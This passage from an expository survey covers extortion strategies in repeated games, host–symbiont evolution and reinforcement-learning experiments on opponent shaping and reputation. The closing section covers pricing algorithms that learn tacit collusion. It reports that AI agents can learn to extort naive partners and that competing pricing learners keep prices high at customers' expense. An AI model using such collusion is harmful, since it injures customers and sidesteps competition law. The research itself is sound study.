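The extortioner always gets three times as much as the other player, who still does best by cooperating every time, although mutual cooperation would have given each of them 2. This fits Wolfe and Plotkin's condition, p − q > c/b, since p − q is 0.6 and c/b is 1/3. A multiple of 1 gives p = 1, which is tit-for-tat. As the multiple grows, p falls towards 1/3 and the incentive to cooperate shrinks towards zero, which limits how much an extortioner can take.

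The calculation uses only the overall share of rounds in which the other player cooperates, so it doesn't matter how that player decides. Press and Dyson prove that a player can't escape the relation by switching strategies rapidly, as long as the extortioner's strategy stays fixed. A longer memory doesn't help either. The relation concerns long-run averages, so the opening moves can break it in a short match.

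Another zero-determinant strategy, the equalizer, sets the other player's payoff directly. With p = 1 and q = 2/3 in the same game, the other player averages 2 per round whether it cooperates or defects. Press and Dyson point out that a player could switch among equalizers to reward any behaviour it liked, for example some feature of the opponent's last 1,000 moves. It would have to switch slowly, because it has to observe the opponent over many rounds before responding.

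Whether extortion succeeds depends on how the other player learns. Press and Dyson's "evolutionary player", usually called a naive learner in the literature on AI agents, adjusts its strategy to raise its own score without considering that its opponent might respond. They simulated such a player improving its score in small steps against an extortioner with a multiple of 5, using payoffs of 3 for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection. In every run, the learner ended up cooperating fully and scoring 1.59 per round, while the extortioner scored 3.94. Press and Dyson had no proof that this always happens.

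A player who expects the extortioner to respond might refuse to cooperate, accepting a loss now in the hope of better terms later. The game then resembles an ultimatum game, in which one player proposes a division and the other either accepts it or leaves both with nothing. But refusing can't win better terms if the extortioner never revises its strategy.

### Extortion within one population

Extortioners do badly once they become common. When two of them meet, each cooperates less than the other did, so cooperation dies out and both get 0. Hilbe and colleagues show that extortioners and unconditional cooperators can coexist if no other strategy is present. In the example with a multiple of 3, extortioners make up a third of that mixture and everyone averages 1.6. A defector entering the mixture would average 2, getting 3 from each cooperator and 0 from each extortioner, so the mixture doesn't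 last.

Extortion can still help a population leave mutual defection. Win-stay, lose-shift can't invade a large population of defectors, because it cooperates every second round and gets nothing back. Extortioners earn the same as defectors in such a population, so their numbers can grow by chance. Win-stay, lose-shift profits against extortioners. With a multiple of 3, it earns about 0.31 per round against them, while they earn 0 from each other. It can therefore spread, and its users then earn 2 from each other. In the simulations of Hilbe and colleagues, adding either extortion or tit-for-tat moved sufficiently large populations from mostly defecting to mostly playing win-stay, lose-shift.

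Population size matters because an extortioner always outscores the player it exploits. In a population of three, a lone win-stay, lose-shift player gets 0.31 from each of two extortioners, a total of 0.62, while each extortioner gets 0.92 from it. Win-stay, lose-shift is guaranteed the higher payoff only when the population is larger than 1 + χ, which is 4 here. Hilbe and colleagues also let mutants adopt any memory-one strategy and drew ten million of them. Extortion did better than chance only in populations of up to about ten.

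Adami and Hintze found the same instability for other prisoner's dilemma payoffs in *Evolutionary instability of Zero Determinant strategies demonstrates that winning isn’t everything* (2012). They also considered players who recognise their own kind and extort only outsiders. They expect the advantage from recognition to be short-lived, because opponents would evolve to defeat it.

These results assume that players copy whoever earns more. In *Evolution of extortion in structured populations*, Szolnoki and Perc (2014) compared copying with a rule under which players consider what a different strategy would earn against their current neighbours. Players interacted only with neighbours on a network, and b − c was always 1. Extortion again did poorly under copying. Under the other rule, populations of cooperators and defectors lost all cooperation once b reached 1.09, but adding extortioners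 with a multiple of 1.5 preserved some cooperation up to b = 2. An exploited cooperator earns less than the extortioner next to it, so a player who copies success will start to extort. But a player who compares its own options finds that cooperating with extortioners earns more than defecting against them.

Selection among copies of an AI agent resembles the copying rule, while training an agent on its own reward is closer to the rule that compares options. The finding that extortion fades in a large population therefore applies more directly to selection among copies.

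### When one population changes faster

Extortioners don't meet each other if they belong to one population and their partners belong to another. Hilbe and colleagues simulated 80 hosts, each with its own group of 25 symbionts, organisms that live closely with the host. Each host played a repeated donation game with its symbionts, with b = 3 and c = 1. All players started as unconditional cooperators. More successful players left more offspring, sometimes with slightly altered memory-one strategies. The relative evolutionary rate is how fast the symbionts changed divided by how fast the hosts did.

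At a relative evolutionary rate of 1, both populations ended up always defecting. At 500, the symbionts first gained by cooperating less. But over 1,000 host generations, the hosts came to use extortion, and their symbionts went back to cooperating. The hosts ended with more than 90% of the surplus and a payoff above 2, the value of mutual cooperation, while the symbionts' payoff was close to 0. Hilbe and colleagues present these as typical runs at one set of parameters, so the 90% figure may not hold for others.

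The table helps explain the change by showing what a host would earn in the long run if its symbionts had time to find their best reply.

| Host's strategy | Symbionts' best reply | Host's payoff | Symbiont's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | Always defect | −1 | 3 |
| Always defect | Always defect | 0 | 0 |
| Tit-for-tat | Always cooperate | 2 | 2 |
| Extortion, multiple of 3 | Always cooperate | 2.4 | 0.8 |
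| Extortion, multiple of 9 | Always cooperate | 2.57 | 0.29 |

A host that suddenly defects against cooperating symbionts gets 3, more than any payoff in the hosts' column. If both sides change at the same pace, selection can reward that host before its symbionts respond. But if the symbionts change 500 times as fast, they soon stop cooperating and the gain disappears. Selection then favours extortioners, the hosts that do best after their symbionts have adapted.

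Damore and Gore, in *A slowly evolving host moves first in symbiotic interactions*, describe this as a change in the order of moves. When symbionts evolve much faster than hosts, the result is the same as in a game where the host moves first and the symbionts reply. Moving first helps the host in a mutualism, a relationship that benefits both species, but hurts it when the two are antagonists, just as the player who moves first in rock-scissors-paper loses.

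### When the faster side gains

Biologists call the advantage of slow evolution the Red King effect, a name that goes back to Bergstrom and Lachmann's *The Red King effect* (2003). The opposite is the Red Queen effect, in which the faster-evolving species gets the larger share. Gao and colleagues obtain both effects from a single model.

The model uses the snowdrift game, in which a job needs doing and anyone who helps shares the cost. With a benefit of 2 to each player and a total cost of 1, two cooperators get 1.5 each. A lone cooperator gets 1 and its partner gets 2, and if nobody cooperates both get 0. Each side would like the other to do the work, but would rather do it alone than leave it undone. When two populations play this game, one ends up always cooperating and the other always defecting, and the defecting population gets more.

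Members of each population do better by cooperating as long as less than two-thirds of the other population cooperates. Suppose half of each population cooperates at the start. Cooperation grows in both, but the faster population passes two-thirds first. Defection then becomes the better choice for the slower population, which ends up with the larger payoff. If both start at 90%, defection grows in both, the faster population drops below two-thirds first, and the slower one ends up cooperating while the faster one defects.

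If one population starts above two-thirds and the other below, speed makes no difference. When the difference in speed is very large, the slower side gains from two-thirds of all starting points, the same fraction as the threshold. With a threshold below one-half, the faster side would gain from most starting points.

Gao and colleagues find that group size and rewards move this threshold. In a large group, a few cooperators are enough to do the job, so defecting is usually the better choice and the faster side gains more often. A large enough reward for joint cooperation raises the threshold above one-half again and returns the advantage to the slower side. The slower host tends to gain when it alone deals with many symbionts, but the faster symbionts tend to gain when there are also many hosts. In the simulations, the faster species changed eight times as fast as the slower one.

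Which of the two effects occurs depends on the immediate incentive, because a faster population moves sooner toward strategies with higher current payoffs. Speed is a disadvantage when the incentive is to give way, as it is for symbionts facing extortion, and an advantage when the incentive is to take the better position before the other side can.

In *Learning, evolution and population dynamics*, Jost and Li (2010) studied buyers and sellers who meet at random and each name a price between 0 and 50. They trade if the buyer's offer is at least the seller's demand. Every price is an equilibrium, and the best one for the sellers is the worst for the buyers. Populations with simpler strategies usually did better because they reached a favourable price sooner, and the other side then had to accept it. Since partners changed every round, nobody could extort a particular opponent.

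The simple rule doesn't always hold for antagonists either. *Asymmetric arms races between predators and prey* cites earlier work in which fast evolution always helps an antagonist, but the predator is ahead in some of its own numerical examples and the prey in others. Evidence from living mutualisms is limited. *The extended phenotypes of marine symbioses*, a review of corals and their algae, notes that the Red King idea may need changes where one coral colony hosts many algal cells, and that such models still need empirical data.

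### Evolution of the learning rules

Selection can act on the rules by which players learn their strategies, as well as on the strategies themselves. In *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games*, McAvoy, Kates-Harbeck and colleagues (2021) first paired selfish learners in a repeated donation game with b = 2 and c = 1. Each learner repeatedly tries a small random change to its memory-one strategy and accepts it only if its own payoff rises. Of 100,000 pairs with random starting strategies, about 6% ended in mutual cooperation, and most of the rest ended in mutual defection.

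The alternative rule switches between two aims. It mostly accepts changes that raise the players' total payoff when their payoffs are close, and changes that narrow the gap when they are far apart. When one player used this rule and the other learned selfishly, most pairs ended up cooperating. Starting from mutual defection, the player with the alternative rule begins to cooperate occasionally, even though this lowers its own payoff. It then reaches a strategy that rewards cooperation, and its selfish partner learns to cooperate because doing so now earns it more. Both aims are necessary. A player that pursued only a higher total ended up cooperating with a defector, and one that pursued only equality often settled for equally low payoffs.

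McAvoy and colleagues then used the replicator equation to model competition between the two learning rules. The result depended on how many learning steps a player took before selection compared payoffs. With fewer than about 20 steps, selfish learning won, because a player using the alternative rule had lost payoff by cooperating first and its partner had not yet responded. With more than about 60, the alternative rule could spread from a small minority and eliminate selfish learning. In between, whichever rule was common enough at the start won. Selfish learning is therefore unstable only when learning rules change slowly compared with strategies. Even then, it could survive in games where two selfish learners reach the highest average payoff.

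The length of a generation determines how much individual learning can matter. Jost and Li note that if selection happened after every round, players would have no chance to benefit from experience. An owner who replaces poorly performing AI agents after a few games would tend to favour selfish learners, even if other learners would eventually have earned more.

Concern for fairness also affects how players respond to extortion. McAvoy and colleagues reanalysed an experiment in which people unknowingly played against an extortionate or a generous computer program. Full cooperation paid best against both. People cooperated in about 31% of the first three rounds. In the last three, they cooperated 85% of the time with the generous program and 33% of the time with the extortionate one.

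The result changes when people know that their opponent is a machine. In the experiments in *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma*, people who knew this and had enough rounds to learn cooperated about equally with extortionate and generous programs. More than half of the extortionate programs averaged a higher payoff than mutual cooperation would have given them. People may accept a machine's fixed strategy more easily because they can't hope to change it by refusing to cooperate.

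### Learning as a route for evolution

Learning can also take a population to a strategy that selection alone fails to reach. *Evolution of cooperation facilitated by reinforcement learning with adaptive aspiration levels* (Tanabe and Masuda, 2011) simulated 500 players who repeat a move if its payoff is higher than the level they aspire to and otherwise tend to switch. Each pair played 200 rounds per generation. In each round, both players scored 4 if they cooperated and 2 if they defected, while a lone defector scored 5 and a lone cooperator 0. Players inherited a starting aspiration level and a learning rate, which set how quickly that level moved towards recent payoffs. They didn't inherit anything learned during play.

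A player whose aspiration lies between 2 and 4 behaves like win-stay, lose-shift, while one who aspires to less than 2 is content with mutual defection. Without learning, a population that starts with low aspirations can't evolve aspirations above 2, because players who aspire to slightly more do worse among contented defectors.

Occasional mistakes let learners get past this barrier. Suppose both players aspire to about 2 and one cooperates by accident. The other player gets 5, and its aspiration rises. When both defect in the next round, the payoff of 2 no longer satisfies that player, so it tries cooperating. The first player defects in that round and gets 5, which raises its own aspiration above 2. Both players now want more than mutual defection pays, and they move to mutual cooperation.

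This works only if they learn slowly enough. The partner's aspiration drops when it tries to cooperate and earns 0, and it stays above 2 only if the learning rate is below about 0.18. A faster learner has already lost too much of the rise in aspiration that followed its lucky payoff of 5.

Over five runs, the average learning rate first passed 0.1 after about 26,000 generations, and the average starting aspiration passed 2 after about 376,000. Players then cooperated almost from the start of a game and had little left to learn. Biologists use the term "Baldwin effect" for cases where learning guides evolution towards a behaviour that later becomes inborn. Only one player copies another in each generation, so 376,000 generations amount to only about 750 copying events per member of the population.

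The route required some mistakes, but cooperation was no longer stable at an error rate of 10%. When Tanabe and Masuda reduced the payoffs of players that could learn, a large enough reduction often prevented the first step.

### Host and symbiont as AI agents

The closest AI counterpart to an extorting host is an agent that keeps a fixed extortion strategy while its partner continues to train. Press and Dyson's relation applies to this pair even without a population. If the partner is a naive learner, it will probably learn to cooperate, and faster training only makes this happen sooner.

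A programmer can write an extortion strategy directly, but slowness alone won't lead an agent to learn one. Suppose a slow naive learner uses p = 0.6 and q = 0 against a partner that always cooperates. If it lowers p to 0.5, its payoff rises at once from 2.4 to 2.5. Because it treats its partner as fixed, it has a reason to keep lowering p. Once p falls below 1/3, the partner loses by cooperating and learns to defect, and both end up with 0.

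In Hilbe and colleagues' model, the hosts avoided this because selection compared them after their symbionts had adapted. A slow AI agent would likewise have to keep each candidate strategy long enough for its partner to respond before judging the result. A learning-aware agent, which is trained to consider its effect on other players' learning, could do this deliberately.

The two sides must also be separate populations. If copies of one agent play both roles, extortioners meet each other and get 0. Agents that always buy and agents that always sell are more like hosts and symbionts. Wolfe and Plotkin's players all belonged to one population, and the slow learners helped restore reciprocity instead of taking a larger share.

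The symbionts in the model also can't leave their host, whereas an AI agent or its owner may be able to choose another partner. If the agent could get 0.5 per round with another partner, an extortioner in the game with b = 3 and c = 1 must leave it at least that much, which limits the extortioner's multiple to 5.

It isn't always obvious which AI agent adapts more slowly. In experiments by Weis and colleagues, one network learned to exploit another whose weights were frozen. The frozen network was the faster one, in the symbiont's position, because it still adapted within each game. Training changed the other network only between games, and could reward whatever drew the most cooperation from the frozen one.

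## Training experiments with reinforcement learners

### Why naive learners defect

In 1996, Sandholm and Crites studied Q-learners that played the repeated prisoner's dilemma against each other. Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017) studied the game in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* using learners that follow a gradient, which means they adjust their parameters in the direction that raises their payoff fastest. In their version, mutual cooperation pays each player −1 and mutual defection −2, while a lone defector gets 0 and a lone cooperator −3. Adding 2 to every payoff turns this into the donation game with b = 2 and c = 1.

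In 50 training runs, pairs of naive learners ended up defecting and averaged about −2 per round. They had their exact gradients, so sampling noise can't explain the result. Learners that estimated the gradient from sampled games also failed to cooperate. Foerster and colleagues describe this failure as consistent with the findings of Sandholm and Crites.

A possible reason is Wolfe and Plotkin's condition that extra cooperation raises a player's payoff only if the partner's responsiveness, p − q, exceeds c/b, which is 1/2 here. Players who start with random probabilities respond to each other too weakly on average, so both learn to cooperate less. Some Q-learners in the mathematical results did escape from defection, but they had the help of optimistic starting estimates or noisy updates.

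### Looking one update ahead

Foerster and colleagues proposed a learning rule called LOLA, after the initials of the paper's title. A naive learner improves its payoff against its partner's current strategy. A LOLA learner improves its payoff against the strategy that its partner will have after one more naive update. It replaces V₁(θ₁, θ₂) with

V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂), where Δθ₂ = η∇V₂

Here θ₁ and θ₂ are the two players' parameters, V₁ and V₂ are their expected payoffs, η is the size of player 2's learning step, and ∇V₂ is the gradient of player 2's payoff with respect to its own parameters. That gradient depends on θ₁ because player 1's behaviour affects which actions give player 2 a higher payoff. LOLA "differentiates through" the update, meaning it calculates how a small change in θ₁ would alter Δθ₂ and how that would in turn affect V₁.

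A simplified example shows why this leads to reciprocity. Player A cooperates with probability p = 0.75 after B cooperated and q = 0.25 after B defected, and B cooperates at random in half of all rounds. With b = 2 and c = 1, raising either p or q lowers A's payoff by 0.5 per unit, so a naive A lowers both. B's payoff changes by 2(p − q) − 1 for each unit of extra cooperation. At the current values of p and q, this change is 0, so B has no reason to cooperate more or less. But if A raised p to 0.85, the change would be 0.2, and B would learn to cooperate more.

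Each unit of extra cooperation by B raises A's payoff by 1.5. With η = 0.5, the look-ahead adds 1.5 × 2 × 0.5 = 1.5 to A's gradient for p and subtracts the same amount from its gradient for q. A's gradients are then +1 for p and −2 for q, so A raises p, lowers q and moves towards tit-for-tat.

In experiments by Foerster and colleagues, pairs of LOLA learners mostly ended up playing tit-for-tat. A LOLA learner also earned more than a naive partner, and LOLA had the highest average payoff in a tournament against other learning algorithms. Players therefore had a selfish reason to adopt it.

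LOLA needs the partner's parameters, or an estimate of them from the partner's moves, and it assumes that the partner is naive. This assumption is false when two LOLA learners meet. *COLA* (2022) calls their behaviour "arrogant", because each expects to shape its partner without adapting to being shaped. LOLA can also move players away from stable resting points of the learning process. *LOQA* (2024) lists several attempted fixes, including one that blends LOLA with a more stable rule.

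Advantage Alignment, a later method, changes the credit an agent gives its own actions. *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) gives the formula. An action's advantage is how much better it is than the agent's average behaviour in the same situation. The method adds a term to the agent's own advantage. This term is the product of the agent's accumulated past advantages and the partner's advantage from the current actions. It favours actions that help the partner if the agent has done well so far, and actions that hurt the partner if the agent has done badly. The formula sums these terms over all partners, so it also applies to groups.

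### Many updates as one long episode

The other approach to learning awareness doesn't require a formula for the partner's update. In *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients*, Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024) have a learning-aware agent play against a naive partner through many of the partner's updates, and they treat the whole sequence as one episode. The agent remembers the earlier games, so it can see how its partner has changed. If the partner's learning rule stays fixed, the partner's learning is part of the environment, and the agent faces an ordinary single-agent problem.

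Suppose the naive partner updates after each batch of 64 parallel 20-round games, and the long episode covers ten batches. The learning-aware agent then plays 200 rounds in each of 64 parallel sequences, or 12,800 rounds in all, before it updates its own parameters once. The partner updates ten times in that period.

Batches make it hard to assign credit. A single move in one of the 64 games contributes only 1/64 of the evidence for the partner's next update, but that update changes the partner's behaviour in all 64 games that follow. Meulemans and colleagues therefore credit each move with the later payoffs averaged over the whole batch, and add up the effects of all moves instead of averaging them. They found that an earlier method, M-FOS, gave too much weight to the current game and lost the signal about how the partner was learning.

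Like the slow hosts of Hilbe and colleagues, the learning-aware agent judges its behaviour by what it earns after its partner has responded.

### How extortion can lead to cooperation

Meulemans and colleagues explain in three steps why learning awareness can produce cooperation, even though one might expect it to produce exploitation. Weis and colleagues summarise this explanation.

1. Against a naive learner, the best strategy is extortion. The learning-aware agent rewards cooperation just enough for the naive learner to cooperate more, and keeps most of the gain.
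2. When two agents that have learned to extort meet, each one's attempt to shape the other makes the other more cooperative.
3. Cooperation therefore emerges in a mixed population. Naive partners teach the agents to extort, which keeps them away from mutual defection, and learning-aware partners turn extortion into cooperation.

The second step is consistent with the earlier result that two extortioners get 0 from each other, because that result applies to players whose strategies are fixed. An extortioner's partner gains by cooperating more, even if the partner is an extortioner too. If both can still learn, both have an incentive to cooperate more.

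### One agent on two clocks

Weis and colleagues tested whether this process needs separate naive and learning-aware agents. Their learners were small recurrent neural networks, which process a game one round at a time and carry a summary of it forward. Each game lasted 100 rounds, with b = 2 and c = 1. The learners played half their games against other learners and half against memory-one players with five randomly drawn probabilities, one for the first move and four for later moves. The learners were not told which kind of opponent they faced.

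The experiments used two training methods. The first, advantage actor-critic (A2C), is a standard neural-network form of actor-critic learning. In the second, predictive policy improvement (PPI), a network learns to predict the moves and rewards in a game. The agent then uses these predictions to simulate the next 15 rounds after each possible move and favours the move with the better outcome.

With both methods, the learners came to cooperate with each other. The results cover ten random seeds (separate runs with different random numbers). Weis and colleagues then removed one feature of the training at a time. Learners ended in mutual defection when they trained only against another learner. They also did so when they played the mixed pool but received a label at the start that identified the opponent. For a memory-one opponent, the label gave its exact probabilities.

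Both failures support the same explanation. A learner that faces unknown opponents has to work out what each one does and adapt during the game. This makes it vulnerable to extortion, which gives other learners a reason to reward its cooperation. A learner doesn't need to adapt this way if its opponents don't vary or are labelled. For PPI, removing the memory-one players also meant changing the pretraining games, so that comparison changed two things, but the A2C learners had no such pretraining and still defected.

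Each agent in this experiment acts as both a fast symbiont and a slow host, because it learns in context within a game while training changes its parameters across games. With PPI, the network's parameters stayed fixed for 20,000 games at a time, so in-context learning restarted 20,000 times and covered two million rounds for every phase of training.

Weis and colleagues also tested the steps separately. A new PPI learner that trained against a frozen, adapting network earned about 0.9 per round, and an A2C learner in the same position earned about 1.25. Only the A2C learner earned more than the 1 per round that mutual cooperation yields. The PPI learner still took the larger share of the payoff, which is the sign of extortion in its case.

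When two extortioners trained against each other with PPI, cooperation rose both within games and across training. With A2C, over five seeds, the pairs first moved towards cooperation, but some later fell back into defection, which Weis and colleagues attribute to unstable training. The evidence that mutual extortion leads to cooperation is therefore stronger for PPI than for A2C.

The fixed length of the games is another weak point, because a network that reads the whole game could learn to recognize the last round and defect in it. Weis and colleagues consider 100 rounds long enough for networks of this size to behave as if the game had no end. A larger network might learn to count the rounds, and backward induction would then apply.

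The designers also chose to use random opponents. Drawing each probability evenly between 0 and 1 produces a wide range of behaviour, so some opponents reward cooperation and others don't. An AI agent that trained mainly against unconditional defectors would gain little from developing the same ability to adapt.

### Building in retaliation

A designer can also build reciprocity into an agent and let its partner learn. Morri, Abusitta and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation*, did this for two-player games. Their agent learns the value of each pair of moves from its own rewards. It also predicts its partner's response to each move and uses its own value estimates to judge the outcome from the partner's position. It adds the partner's estimated value to its own in cooperative mode and subtracts it in defecting mode.

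The prisoner's dilemma in these experiments is the donation game with b = 3 and c = 1, with 1 added to every payoff. Mutual cooperation pays 3 each, mutual defection pays 1 each, and a lone defector gets 4 while its partner gets 0. An agent in the cooperative mode gives both players' payoffs equal weight. In a single round against a cooperator, cooperating therefore scores 3 + 3 = 6 and defecting scores 4 + 0 = 4. Against a defector, cooperating scores 0 + 4 = 4 and defecting scores 1 + 1 = 2. The mode favours cooperation whatever the partner does, so a selfish partner can exploit it. Against a learner trained with PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, an agent that stayed in this mode averaged 0.7 per round while its partner averaged 3.7.

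To prevent this, the agent keeps a running total of how far its partner's moves fall short of what a cooperative partner would do. When the total passes a threshold, the agent defects for a set number of rounds and then returns to cooperation. Two PPO learners playing each other earned a combined 2 per round, the value of mutual defection. A PPO learner paired with the switching agent reached a combined 5.99 out of a possible 6. The result was the same whether the agent was trained beforehand or learned alongside its partner.

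This is good evidence that an ordinary learner will cooperate when its partner retaliates and forgives, but not that retaliation emerges from training. Morri and colleagues wrote the switching rule and chose its threshold and the length of the punishment. The agent's design also assumes that its partner has similar preferences. It still worked when the two players' payoffs differed in size, as long as they had the same order.

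Retaliation helped less in a more complex game. In CleanUp-Lite, two agents move around a small grid where they can pick apples for a reward or clean a river for no reward, and apples grow only if the river is clean enough. Either agent can also zap the other, putting it out of action for five rounds. The average combined reward was 14 for two PPO learners, 16 for a PPO learner paired with the switching agent, and 18 for a PPO learner paired with the agent that always cooperated. The ranges over five runs overlap, so the order is uncertain. The switching agent attempted about 60,000 zaps in training, compared with 11,000 when two of the cooperative agents played together.

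Altmann, Phan and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards*, went further and changed the payoffs. Their agents report rewards to their neighbours and adjust their own rewards by the differences. Suppose one player keeps exploiting the other under the payoffs used by Foerster and colleagues, so that their average rewards are 0 and −3. The adjustment takes 3 from the defector and gives 3 to the cooperator, which swaps their payoffs. Cooperation is then the better move whatever the other player does, so the game is no longer a prisoner's dilemma. Altmann and colleagues prove that the incentive to cooperate survives when all rewards shift or change scale, whereas an earlier method with learned incentives lost cooperation after simple rescaling. But the method depends on agents following the protocol, and a selfish agent would do better to ignore the adjustment.

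### Learning what counts as a good reputation

The mathematical models of reputation fixed the rule for judging others in advance. Song, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Cooperate with Emergent Reputation via Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, let agents learn the rule and their behaviour together, using only their rewards from the game. Each agent keeps a private score between −1 and 1 for every other agent. It updates these scores using information from its neighbours in a social network and from its last two encounters with the partner it has just met.

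Ten agents played a donation game with b = 0.5 and c = 0.3 in episodes of 50 steps, with random pairs at each step. In a network with a few highly connected agents, the cooperation rate reached 0.726, averaged over six runs. Cooperation failed to emerge when Song and colleagues removed the part that judges direct encounters, and it fell when they removed the gossip. Their method produced more cooperation than LOLA and Advantage Alignment in this group. They suggest that those methods made poor use of the reputation scores, so the comparison is weak evidence of how the methods would do in a group without reputations.

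The result was sensitive to the starting scores and to honesty:

| Condition, 10 agents | Cooperation rate |
|---|---|
| All scores start at 0 | 0.726 |
| All scores start at −1 | 0.56 |
| Scores start at random | 0.48 |
| All scores start at 1 | 0.38 |
| Scores start at 0, agents can misreport them | 0.47 |

With 30 agents the rate was 0.398, and with 60 it was 0.336. Song and colleagues suspect that gossip takes longer to spread through a larger network, but the larger groups may simply have had less training. The algorithm updates after each episode, and episodes were longer for larger groups. All groups were compared after 30,000 steps, by which point ten agents would have had 600 updates and 60 agents only 100.

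The agents can also learn an odd rule. When everyone was connected to everyone else, agents tended to switch actions with each partner, defecting if they had last cooperated and cooperating if they had last defected. Two such agents alternate between mutual cooperation and mutual defection, which gives each an average of 0.1 per round instead of the 0.2 from steady cooperation. Song and colleagues describe this as a Nash equilibrium and show that a player who defects once, then returns to the rule, gains nothing.

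However, a player who always defects would gain. In the simplified two-player description, an agent's next move depends on its own last move, so it keeps cooperating every second round even against a constant defector. The defector's payoff alternates between 0.5 and 0, for an average of 0.25. The agents had therefore learned to coordinate with each other, but by this description their rule does not protect them from a persistent defector.

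### Who meets whom

In *The Role of Network Topology and Opponent Information in Shaping Cooperation*, Son, Hailes and Musolesi (2026) placed 32 Q-learners on networks that determined who could play whom. The learners used small neural networks instead of the usual table of estimates. Each learner saw only its current partner's last move, and b was five times c. They generated 100 networks of each of three types and trained the learners for 100,000 rounds on each network.

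More connections led to more defection. In networks with links placed at random, most runs ended in complete mutual defection when each possible link had more than a 20% chance of existing. Shorter paths between agents had a similar effect. In networks built around a few hubs, the share of mutual defection stayed below 0.6 when the average path was longer than three links, but often exceeded 0.8 when the average was under 2.5.

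Son and colleagues explain the effect of connections through the discount factor, γ. Cooperating with a tit-for-tat player benefits an agent in the next round only if the next partner also reciprocates. An agent with many neighbours is less likely to meet the same strategy twice in a row, which has a similar effect to lowering γ. Path length also had an effect when the average number of neighbours was held constant, probably because shorter paths let defection spread faster.

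In the reputation experiment, any two agents can meet, and the network instead carries gossip. Song and colleagues expect short paths to help cooperation there because gossip spreads faster, but path length alone can't explain their results. Their fully connected groups, which have the shortest possible paths, cooperated less than groups with hubs.

In a second experiment, Son and colleagues let agents choose partners from the whole population, with 20 runs of 200,000 rounds for each condition. Partner choice sustained mutual cooperation when agents saw only a partner's past moves. It fell below 0.3 when they saw the partner's identity and just one past move, but mutual cooperation was above 0.5 when they saw the identity and five or ten past moves.

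This happens because a cooperator can have more to learn than a defector. A defector needs to learn to exploit only the one partner it picks. A cooperator attracts many partners, and if it treats each one separately, it has to learn to retaliate against every defector in turn. A longer history lets it apply one rule to all defectors.

Identity information also destroyed cooperation in the experiment by Weis and colleagues, but for a different reason: the labels removed the need to adapt during a game. In both cases, agents cooperated more when they had to judge a partner by its behaviour. Designers who give AI agents reliable identities may therefore also need to supply a record of each agent's past conduct.

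### The amount of training

The experiments count their training in different units. The table covers those that report enough detail to compare.

| Experiment | Length of an episode or game | Training in one run | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weis and colleagues, PPI | 100 rounds | 30 phases of 20,000 games, after 200,000 games for pretraining | 10 |
| Song and colleagues, 10 agents | 50 steps | 30,000 steps, about 600 updates | 6 |
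| Son and colleagues, fixed networks | No fixed partner | 100,000 rounds, with an update after each | 100 networks of each type |
| Son and colleagues, partner choice | No fixed partner | 200,000 rounds, with an update after each | 20 per condition |

The PPI figures add up to 800,000 games, or 80 million rounds. The network trains from scratch in each phase, making ten passes over all the games collected so far in batches of 256. These settings imply more than half a million parameter updates over the 30 phases.

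A2C needed far more play than PPI. Weis and colleagues show that A2C learners were still moving toward cooperation after 70,000 training iterations with a batch size of 4,096. If each item in a batch is one game, that is about 287 million games. PPI had reached a similar stage by its eighth phase, after at most 360,000 games including pretraining. Two training methods can therefore differ by a factor of several hundred in how many rounds learners need to start cooperating in the same game.

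These figures don't convert directly into wall-clock time. Song and colleagues trained on a desktop computer with one graphics card, but neither they, Morri and colleagues, nor Son and colleagues report how many hours training took. PPI also does more computation per move because it simulates 15 rounds ahead before choosing, so its advantage in hours could be much smaller than its advantage in games.

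## Simulated markets run by pricing algorithms

### Why price competition is a prisoner's dilemma

Two firms that sell similar products can each win customers by undercutting the other, but if both do so, both earn less than if they had kept their prices high. Price competition is therefore a prisoner's dilemma, and it is a repeated one because firms keep setting prices. When firms cooperate by keeping prices high, their customers are harmed. Economists call this collusion, or tacit collusion if the firms never communicate. Competition law mostly targets explicit agreements, so tacit collusion between programs could escape it.

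The table shows a version with only two prices, which den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel analyse in *Artificial Collusion* (2022). Each unit costs 1 to supply. The lower price, 1.47, is the equilibrium when firms can choose any price and play once. The higher price, 1.93, maximises their joint profit. The figures are profits per 100 potential customers, with the row firm's profit first.

| | Other charges 1.93 | Other charges 1.47 |
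|---|---|---|
| Charge 1.93 | 33.8, 33.8 | 11.8, 36.8 |
| Charge 1.47 | 36.8, 11.8 | 22.3, 22.3 |

In this model, each firm earns more by charging 1.47 than 1.93, whichever of the two prices the other charges. Yet both earn about 50% more if both charge 1.93 than if both charge 1.47. At the higher price, the share of customers who buy from neither firm rises from about 6% to 27%.

This game differs slightly from a donation game, in which defecting always gains the same amount. Here the lower price gains a firm 3.0 if the other firm's price is high and 10.5 if it is low, so the thresholds from the mathematical results change. Grim trigger can sustain the high price when γ is above 0.21, and win-stay, lose-shift can when γ is above 0.27. If firms can also choose prices in between, undercutting becomes more profitable, because a firm that cuts from 1.93 to about 1.65 earns 41. This raises the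 threshold for grim trigger to about 0.4.

### Two Q-learners and fifteen prices

In 2008, Waltman and Kaymak found that competing Q-learners restricted their output, which raises prices. Even learners without memory did this, though they can't punish a rival, so high prices alone didn't show that the programs had learned to collude. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues examined the learned strategies as well as the prices. Most later work starts from their experiment.

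Two Q-learners set prices at the same time in each period. They choose among 15 evenly spaced prices, ranging from just below the competitive price to just above the monopoly price, and remember both prices from the previous period. Each learner's table has 3,375 entries, one estimate for each of its 15 prices after each of the 15 × 15 = 225 possible pairs of previous prices. The discount factor γ is 0.95. The learners first choose entirely at random, and their exploration rate then falls exponentially.

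Calvano and colleagues treated a pair of learners as settled once neither had changed its preferred response to any pair of previous prices for 100,000 consecutive periods. This took from about 400,000 periods to several million, depending on how quickly exploration faded, and averaged 850,000 in the middle of the range they tested. Settling is slow because each update changes only one table entry, and a learner can't settle while its rival is still choosing many prices at random.

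The profit gain is how far profits rose from the competitive level (0%) towards the monopoly level (100%). It averaged between 70% and 90% across all the combinations of learning rate and exploration tested. In the combination studied most closely, with 1,000 runs, it was 85%.

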